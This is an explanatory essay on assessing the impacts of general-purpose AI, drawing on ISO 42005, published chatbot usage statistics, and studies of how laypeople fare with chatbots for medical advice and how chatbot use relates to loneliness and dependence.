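# Impact assessment of general-purpose AI when harm depends on how people use it

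## What is an impact assessment, and why does a general-purpose system strain it?

An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying, estimating and reducing the effects of a project or product on people. US law has called for environmental impact assessments since 1970, and governments and companies have more recently adapted the procedure to software and then to AI. The assessor usually does most of the work before the product goes into use, and starts from a statement of what the product is for.

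With general-purpose AI, that starting point is hard to supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The same chatbot, for example, can write a children's story or rank job applicants, and the harms worth worrying about in those two uses have little in common. The harm depends largely on who uses the chatbot, for what, and what they do with the answer. Many harmful uses are still easy to predict, and developers can prevent some of them outright.

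### From environmental law to algorithms

The environmental impact statement, the model for later impact assessments, entered US law with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, 2023). Congress intended the act for government projects, but it also covered private projects that needed federal money or a federal permit, so companies have been writing these statements for about as long as agencies have. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) traces the idea's spread to privacy, human rights, data protection and police technology. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues proposed a version for public agencies that use automated decisions (*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, 2018). Canada's federal government requires many of its own institutions to complete an algorithmic impact assessment.

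Selbst argues that an impact assessment should make builders think methodically about consequences while changes are still easy to make, and should leave a record of decisions and reasons that regulators can learn from later. He considers the approach most useful where only the builder knows enough to estimate the effects but has too little incentive to do so. AI companies fit that description well, but the method is weak for the same reason, since the company with the poor incentive does the assessment. Selbst expects the record-keeping to work better than the early reflection, at least in the short term.

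### The steps

ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for AI impact assessment, dates from May 2025. Its procedure, condensed from the contents that ISO (2025) lists, is roughly as follows.

1. Describe the system and its purpose: what it can do, which uses the developer intends and does not intend, and where and in which languages it will run.
2. List the people it may affect, including those who will never use it.
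3. Estimate how severe each effect would be and how likely. This covers failures of the system and also reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the stated purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable.
4. Choose measures against the harms.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, ideally against thresholds that the organisation fixed beforehand.
6. Record the findings and the reasons.
7. Monitor what happens and review the assessment.

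ISO recommends repeating an impact assessment throughout a system's life, including after release. A developer-stage assessment, which a developer makes before release and never revises in light of real use, therefore omits the post-release step.

Step 3 involves a difficulty that is easy to miss and affects every kind of AI. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a study for the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes an impact from a harm. An impact is something an assessor can measure, such as the difference between a hiring algorithm's error rates for men and women. The harm in this case is that a woman unfairly misses out on the job. The measurement can become a poor guide to the harm it stands for. It can also miss the harm entirely, since a system may hurt people while working exactly as specified. For example, face recognition that never makes a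 mistake could still frighten people away from a demonstration, and no accuracy test would detect that.

### Who does what, and to which thing

An assessor has to say whose conduct the assessment covers. The developer trains the model or builds the system. A deployer, such as a hospital or a school, puts a system built by someone else into use. The end user types the request and acts on the answer. A third party does not use the system but is affected by its output, like a job applicant whom a recruiter's chatbot ranks last. When a company offers its own chatbot to the public, there is no deployer between the developer and the end user.

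Models and systems also differ, though laws and standards often blur the two. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. This distinction can decide who is at fault. In one case they describe, a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material because it found that components around the model had elicited the material.

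Other firms may sit between the developer and the end user. Some fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job), and others build it into an application. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that nobody can then cleanly separate what each firm contributed to the result. They accept that many final uses are hard or impossible for a model's developer to foresee. They also accept that the law seldom holds the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people arrange by telephone. They still reject an exemption for developers, because developers control what they release and the firms further down the chain depend on them. The telephone comparison is also weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot's developer can change how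 it responds to a particular request, while a telephone maker has no such control over a phone.

### What goes wrong when nobody states a purpose

The developer of a tool that predicts which job applicants will do well can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count how often the tool gets them right. According to Wang and colleagues, this is possible because the evaluation has an obvious target, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator can reproduce the result. A general-purpose language model learns to predict missing words, but people use it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore fall back on testing broad abilities such as reasoning, and the link between a reasoning score and performance on any particular task is often tenuous.

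When a system has no set purpose, most steps of the assessment become harder. The assessor can still describe the model and its training data, but cannot list everyone it might affect. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts the concerns in 167 papers on such models into 14 categories, which range from effects on single people to effects on the natural environment. Severity is also hard to judge, because the same false sentence is harmless in a story and dangerous in medical advice. As for likelihood, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that assessors can hardly measure the risks of these systems "without guessing how people will use them". The choice of measures and the decision then depend on that guess. The assessor can still record and review the assessment as usual, but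 has to rely more on review.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students fill in impact assessments during a single 80-minute class in March 2023. The students all had some knowledge of machine learning. They worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the people who would encounter the product. Each team used one of three existing templates, from the US CIO Council (a body of federal technology chiefs), the Canadian Treasury Board or Microsoft. All the teams assessed the same imagined model, which could power a lifelike video chatbot. Half the students were told that a company was turning the model into a tool for first-round job interviews. The other half were told that each end user would describe the character they wanted to talk to, and that the company had not stated a use.

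Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot reported that parts of the form did not fit, whichever of the three templates they used. The complaint came up most with the Canadian form, which requires the assessor to enter the end use. One student thought the form was "designed for someone both creating a model and applying it". Another wrote that the problems would vary by industry and that the form could not really capture them. Part of the misfit arises because the US and Canadian templates are for agencies that plan to use a system, and so require knowledge that a deployer would have. This cannot fully explain the misfit, because Microsoft's template is for product teams and the general-purpose teams had trouble with it too.

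The exercise still changed students' views. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 3.89 to 4.37 among students with the general-purpose chatbot, and from 4.11 to 4.26 among those with the interview tool. Half of all students changed their view of which value was most urgent to protect. But their new concerns reflected the template they had used. Only five students added stereotyping to their top concerns, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which included a prompt about it. Students raised concerns about children after using the US template, the only one with a question about people under 18. This is a bad sign for a product with countless uses, because a harm that no question covers may well go unlisted.

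The study is too small to show much. Its 38 students were split across six combinations of three templates and two products, with about six students, or two teams, in each. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their figures suggestive. The students worked from a one-paragraph description and had no experience of hiring, so some of their complaints about missing information would probably have arisen with any product. The chatbot did not exist, so nobody could check whether the predicted harms were right. The study is decent evidence that these three templates contain questions a team working on a general-purpose system cannot answer, but weak evidence on how much worse the finished assessment would be.

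### Three layers of evaluation

A system's purpose normally gives an evaluator context. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) offers a way to restore that context by separating three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, an evaluator at the capability layer measures how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator examines whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application clearly labels machine-made content. The systemic impact layer covers effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which also depend on factors such as the presence of fact-checking institutions. A high rate of false statements is therefore a warning, but the evaluator needs the other two layers to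 learn whether it amounts to a risk.

Evaluation at every layer can start before release. A developer can run experiments with volunteers, and economists can study the effects of comparable technologies. But when Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023, most were at the capability layer. For a system without a defined use, they suggest inventing plausible uses, the riskiest first, and evaluating those, though they add that this cannot replace evaluating the actual uses later.

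Waiting makes an evaluation more accurate, because early information is poor, but it also leaves less opportunity to change the design. This tension is called Collingridge's dilemma. It is less severe for software developers than for dam builders, because developers can update a product after release, at some cost.

### A formula for expected harm

A line of arithmetic shows where the missing information sits:

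expected harm = N × Σₖ (wₖ × rₖ × sₖ)

N is the number of conversations in some period, and k is a kind of use, meaning a task together with a group of users, such as homework help for teenagers. wₖ is the share of all conversations that are of kind k, and these shares together make up the use mix. The rate rₖ is the fraction of conversations of kind k that lead to harm for the end user or a third party, and sₖ is the average severity of that harm. Σₖ denotes the sum of the products over every kind of use.

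For the job-interview tool, the sum has essentially one term, so the assessor can concentrate on one rate and one severity. For a general-purpose chatbot, the sum needs a term for every use people find for it. Leaving out a use that nobody thought of has the same effect as assuming it causes no harm.

| Term | What the developer settles | What the developer influences | What nobody knows until after release |
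|---|---|---|---|
| N, conversations | Whether to release, and any cap on access | Demand, through price and marketing | The actual number |
| wₖ, share | Which functions exist | The mix, through design, age limits and advertising | The actual mix, including kinds of use that nobody listed |
| rₖ, rate of harm | The model and the safeguards that shape its answers | How people take an answer, through wording and warnings | How often people act on an answer and harm follows |
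| sₖ, severity | Whether the system only answers or can also act, for instance by sending a payment | The stakes, for instance by directing people to a doctor | How badly the harm hits the people it reaches |

Assessors rarely fill in the formula's numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) criticizes the field for failing to carry out quantified risk assessments in keeping with the potential impact of its systems. The formula also adds up harm conversation by conversation, which doesn't always work. If many people use the same model and their ideas become more alike, the loss doesn't appear in any single conversation. Weidinger and colleagues place this sameness at the systemic layer, and an assessor has to consider it separately.

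For some harms, the developer does not need to know how common each use is. If a use is dangerous enough, it makes sense to reduce it however rare it is. Several companies did roughly this in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Restrictions on health questions are harder to judge because they would block many useful answers along with the harmful ones. Whether they do more good than harm depends on who is asking and how often, which a developer can only estimate before release.

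## What do people use general-purpose AI for, and how does that change?

People mostly ask ChatGPT for advice, help with writing, and facts, but the proportions have shifted a lot in two years. The best evidence comes from conversation logs, which record what users asked and what the system answered. AI companies hold these logs and publish statistics about their own products, and they choose the categories and what to leave out.

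### A million ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a study of its consumer product with economists from Duke and Harvard. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. A language model labelled each message by topic and by whether it was probably part of someone's paid work. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's labelling against human labels on a public set of chatbot conversations.

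By mid-2025, three topics accounted for about 77% of messages. Practical guidance (29%) is advice fitted to the person, such as tutoring or a workout plan. Seeking information (24%) covers facts that should be the same for everyone. Writing (24%) is mostly editing, summarising or translating text. Over the whole period, only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. At the volume of June 2025, even 1.9% comes to about 50 million messages a day.

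The sample has gaps that matter for an impact assessment. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and anyone who was not logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts, where harmful use might be more common. The figures include almost no users who said they were teenagers, which limits their value to a developer worried about homework help for that group.

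### Existing users changed what they did

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages also increased, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. A use can therefore shrink as a share of all messages and still cause more harm in total.

Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by when they had signed up, and concluded that the shift away from work came mainly from changing use within each group, rather than from office workers joining first and everyone else following. Later groups did use ChatGPT less for work, but the earliest group had moved away from work almost as far as users overall. This makes such a shift harder for a developer to predict. If newcomers had caused it, a developer might have predicted it with a good forecast of who would join. Because use changed within each group,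 even complete knowledge of the existing users and their habits would have gone out of date.

The comparison follows groups rather than individuals, though. Some people may have moved their work to company accounts, which the sample excludes, and that would lower the work share even if nobody's habits had changed. Still, messages per active user rose in every group. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do. Users can keep discovering new uses even if the developer changes nothing.

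Newer data show the same trend. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. The task count is cumulative and can only go up, so the rise in messages is more informative.

### The 2026 updates

OpenAI now regularly releases usage data under the name Signals. The October 2026 version covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 of its files. The table compares those figures with the 2025 study's.

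| Share of messages | 2025 study, mid-2024 | 2025 study, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 47% | 27% | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The table's two figures for work use, 27% and 32.2%, come from series that also differ for 2024, so they are not evidence that work use recovered after mid-2025. A second article by Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), explains that OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages and restated the earlier months. Signals also covers only users who declared an adult age, while the 2025 study included those who gave no age, which may explain part of the gap. The 2025 study found that information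 seeking rose from 14% to 24% in a year, but *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports a smaller increase in the restated series. The directions of change look solid, but an assessor should not rely on any single percentage.

Some changes in how people use ChatGPT follow from OpenAI's product releases. Multimedia use, which includes making and analysing images, jumped in April 2025 when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then settled well above its old level. OpenAI released another image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, and multimedia has since reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The 2025 jump is clearer evidence that a product change can alter what people use AI for, because multimedia use had already been rising all year when Images 2.0 came out. A developer knows when it is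 about to release a feature like this, so it can reconsider its impact assessment beforehand.

The consumer data overstate the fall in technical help. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, and the data include neither. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

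The mix of users also changed. Rijo found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. In *Work at the Frontier*, a report for OpenAI, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. People doing another occupation's work are presumably worse at spotting bad answers, and this problem would not show up in a list of topics.

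### Chat and automated use

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes similar statistics in its Economic Index. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product and API between 5 and 12 February 2026, and used Claude to match each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In the chat product, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November 2025. Coding was moving to the API, and many casual users had joined. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

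API traffic became more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks rising from 28% of the total in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. Automated sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and automated market trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. Outreach affects third parties, and a trading program can act before anyone has read its output.

The same task can involve very different amounts of human attention. In its Economic Index report covering spring 2026, Anthropic compared ordinary Claude conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. Anthropic also scored how much was left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points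 higher than ordinary conversations, and 0.26 points higher when both ran on the same class of model. An assessment of the model alone would therefore miss some of the difference in human oversight.

The same report shows that a short sample can mislead. Earlier editions each used about a week of data. With continuous sampling, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and requested emotional support more often. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

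Anthropic's customers use AI differently from OpenAI's. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in Claude's chat product, far above the programming share on ChatGPT. A comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that the two companies sort conversations into job tasks at different levels of detail, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a developer could badly misjudge its own product's impact if it assumed that people use it the way they use a competitor's.

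### Do people get better at it?

In the February data, conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 when it also controlled for model, type of use and country.

Anthropic favours the explanation that people learn with practice how to get what they want from Claude. It also acknowledges that early adopters may have been more capable from the start, since many were technical, and that people who got poor results may have quit, leaving long-standing users for whom Claude works well. The controls show that experienced users are not simply bringing easier tasks, but they cannot measure users' initial skill, and the sample excludes people who left. Following the same people from sign-up,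 including those who quit, would be a much better test.

Each explanation implies a different forecast. If people learn, results should improve as a product's users gain experience. If early adopters were better at using the product, average results should get worse as it spreads. If dropout explains the gap, the success rate of long-standing users overstates how well the product serves everyone who tries it. I would not base an assessment on any of these forecasts yet.

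Another reason for caution is that Claude itself rated whether each conversation succeeded. It could count a conversation as successful when the user left happy with a wrong answer, or when an experienced scammer got a convincing letter.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer often has no logs to study. Records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from many companies, are a partial substitute. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Open-weight models handled about a third of the platform's tokens by late 2025. The share of weekly tokens handled by Chinese open-weight models rose from as little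 as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks.

Roleplay accounted for about 52% of open-weight token use on OpenRouter, with programming second. On ChatGPT, games and roleplay made up 0.4% of messages. The true contrast is probably smaller, because OpenRouter's category also includes adult content and some creative dialogue, and counting tokens means one long story can outweigh many short questions. The topic labels come from a classifier applied to up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and they only go back to May 2025. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make ChatGPT's use mix a poor guide for assessing an open-weight model. OpenRouter's records also exclude people who run models privately, who may be the users an assessor most wants to know about.

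### A year after release day

Even an impact assessment based on exact data about ChatGPT use in July 2024 would have been out of date a year later. According to figures from Chatterji and colleagues, about a fifth of messages would have had to change topic to turn the July 2024 mix into that of July 2025. Writing's share of messages fell by a third, technical help's share fell by more than half, and multimedia's share more than tripled. Work fell from nearly half of all use to about a quarter, while the total number of messages grew more than fivefold.

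The list of uses would have stayed accurate longer than the shares. Practical guidance held steady at about 29%, and Anthropic had already seen almost all of its February 2026 tasks in earlier samples. That is encouraging for anyone trying to write such a list before release, but these methods are bad at detecting new kinds of use. OpenAI's classifier uses about two dozen labels, and O*NET describes jobs people already do, so a new use would end up under "other" or the closest existing label.

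## With the same model, how much does the outcome depend on the user?

For medical advice, the outcome depends heavily on the user. When researchers gave three language models full descriptions of patients, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models on the same cases named one about a third of the time. So a developer could know how many people would ask for medical advice and how well its model answers medical questions, and still badly misjudge the outcomes.

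A user's skill affects what they type and which parts of the answer they believe. How much they use the model matters for effects that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. The product's design influences both, so it would be premature to blame only the users. A chatbot can ask for a missing detail, or can be so engaging that people keep talking to it.

The effect of the product is easier to study than the effects of a user's skill or amount of use. Researchers can randomly assign people to different products, which makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the product. They cannot assign skill, and they usually let people decide how much to use a chatbot, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

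### Ten medical scenarios

The best evidence on medical advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

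Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of these scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's.

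| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

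The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, just under half of the control group would have done so. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The study detected no effect of the chatbots, good or bad, on whether people chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. This result is probably a better indicator of harm than the first, since someone with meningitis who goes to hospital can get treatment without knowing the name of the disease. The models on their own were also much less accurate on this measure, averaging 56.3%, so their errors partly explain the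 bad decisions about care.

The 95% figure somewhat overstates the models' performance. An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison with users somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models had probably written the queries. The models actually received the doctors' scenarios, but the objection still holds, since no ordinary patient types out such a complete account. The scoring also favoured long lists, because an answer counted as right if any named condition was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither point affects the comparison between users and the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring.

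### Where the right answers got lost

Accuracy first fell when participants described the scenario to the model. Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with participants they did so only about 69% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. For example, one participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

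A small omission could change the advice completely. As Bean commented in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), "Very, very small words make very big differences." Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room and told the other to rest in a dark room.

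The models were partly at fault. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients often do not know which symptoms matter. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. The models also made mistakes that no participant could have caused. In one conversation, a model gave someone in Britain a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two others, a model focused too heavily on a single phrase that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

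The second, larger loss occurred because participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants in the 30 conversations seemed to have trusted the model because it came across as human. One of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

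Choosing well from a list that is two-thirds wrong is hard for anyone without medical training, so this loss is not purely the user's failure. A model could rank its suggestions, explain how to tell them apart, or flag the one that would be most dangerous to ignore. Some participants coped with bad answers. One person with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

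### Tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a developer could have predicted these failures without recruiting participants. They first tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, using the 236 that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of participants got the answer right.

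Next they replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which received the same scenarios and asked one of the three models for help. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their choice of care level was either always right or always wrong.

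A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line through the simulated and human scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for level of care, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. The results also cover only one way of prompting one 2024 model to act as a patient. Later work has examined other simulations and test formats.

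The human experiment also has limits. Participants read about symptoms rather than feeling them, and had none of the fear of a real emergency. Real patients can also look at a rash or press on a sore stomach, and they might work harder at the conversation than someone earning £2.25. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the control group could use a good free health website. A chatbot might compare better in a country without such a website, or for a rare disease.

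### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. AI has improved a lot since GPT-4o, and a model that asks better questions could reduce both losses. Higher exam scores alone would not show that the gap has narrowed, because the 2024 models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required.

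A large trial in China might help answer this question. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared a language model with an ordinary internet search, according to its registry entry. The trial finished in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published results. The model it tested would also be more than a year old by now.

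*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how newer models open a conversation. In July 2026, the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases they had written, which began with a vague message and revealed the danger later. In one, a patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning, and only afterwards mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, a combination that can be life-threatening.

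In 9 of 12 runs, the model's first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, none of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medication. If the patient had stopped reading after the advice on bland food, the diabetes might never have come up. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. When the patient wrote only that their chest hurt, all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

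Hua and colleagues then repeated the runs with a short instruction telling the model to ask the most important questions first. Early home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 runs to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient the decisive question, about chronic illness or medication, in its first reply.

This was a demonstration with no human users. Hua and colleagues chose cases that would expose the problem and ran each once per model and condition, so nine out of twelve is not an estimate of how often this happens in real life. Some early advice may also be reasonable. The runs do establish that in mid-2026 some widely used models still had a weakness much like the first loss in the 2024 experiment, and that a developer could change part of it with a few sentences of instructions.

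The way a person describes a problem can also skew a newer product's advice. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family had played down the symptoms. How much such tests reveal about real use is disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to the test itself.

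### Would more skilled users do better?

Medical students can diagnose more accurately with a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without one. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of those without one.

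The contrast with Bean and colleagues' participants cannot be attributed to medical training, because the cases differed as well as the people. A rare disease that no student could name unaided leaves far more room for a model to help than a common cold does. The trial randomised access to a model, not skill, so it is good evidence that students benefited on these cases but does not show how laypeople would have done on them.

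Medical training doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since some experts evidently ignore good advice, as some laypeople do. Bean and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists who had AI help were no better at reading chest X-rays than those without it, and again the AI did better alone.

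A cleaner test would give all participants the same model and the same cases, and randomly assign half the participants to a short lesson on what to tell the model. That would measure the effect of a skill people can learn. Anthropic's comparison of newer and long-standing Claude users could not isolate that effect.

### What the product can do for the user

If patients don't know what to mention, the chatbot could ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a chatbot designed to ask people for more context with a baseline that rarely did. 130 people in the US tried both with their own health questions. They found the one designed to ask for context more helpful and more relevant to their situation, and they tended to have longer conversations with it.

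*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on the Google Health App. Researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two structured versions that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the structured versions as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances. Safety ratings were similarly high for all three. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

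The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the design probably caused these differences, without users first having to become more skilled. But feeling prepared does not guarantee a better decision, and neither study measured whether people identified their condition or chose the right care. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. A developer that relied on user satisfaction would have wrongly judged GPT-4o a success.

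### Four weeks with a chatbot

A conversation about a medical question can go wrong on its own, but loneliness and dependence develop over weeks, so the amount of use becomes important. Correlation is easiest to mistake for causation when studying how the amount of use affects people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed by mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant liked). Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic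 use, meaning compulsive or excessive use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, whichever voice and conversation type they were assigned. In the revised version of the paper, the assignments themselves had no significant effect on these outcomes.

The first version, from March 2025, had reported several differences between the groups. For example, users of either voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because being assigned text or a particular voice affected how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for that group, but would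 be compared with a typical user of the engaging voice. The adjustment thus compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

The same figures show that the amount of use is not entirely the user's choice. A developer may increase use by making a voice more engaging. Some of the extra time could reflect how long it takes to speak and listen, but that would not explain why people spent longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one.

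### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

More time with a chatbot could make people lonelier, people who are becoming lonelier could turn to a chatbot, or something else, such as a break-up or a lost job, could cause both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps account for differences that already existed but not for events during the study, such as a break-up in the second week.

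The study also did not include people who used no chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this.

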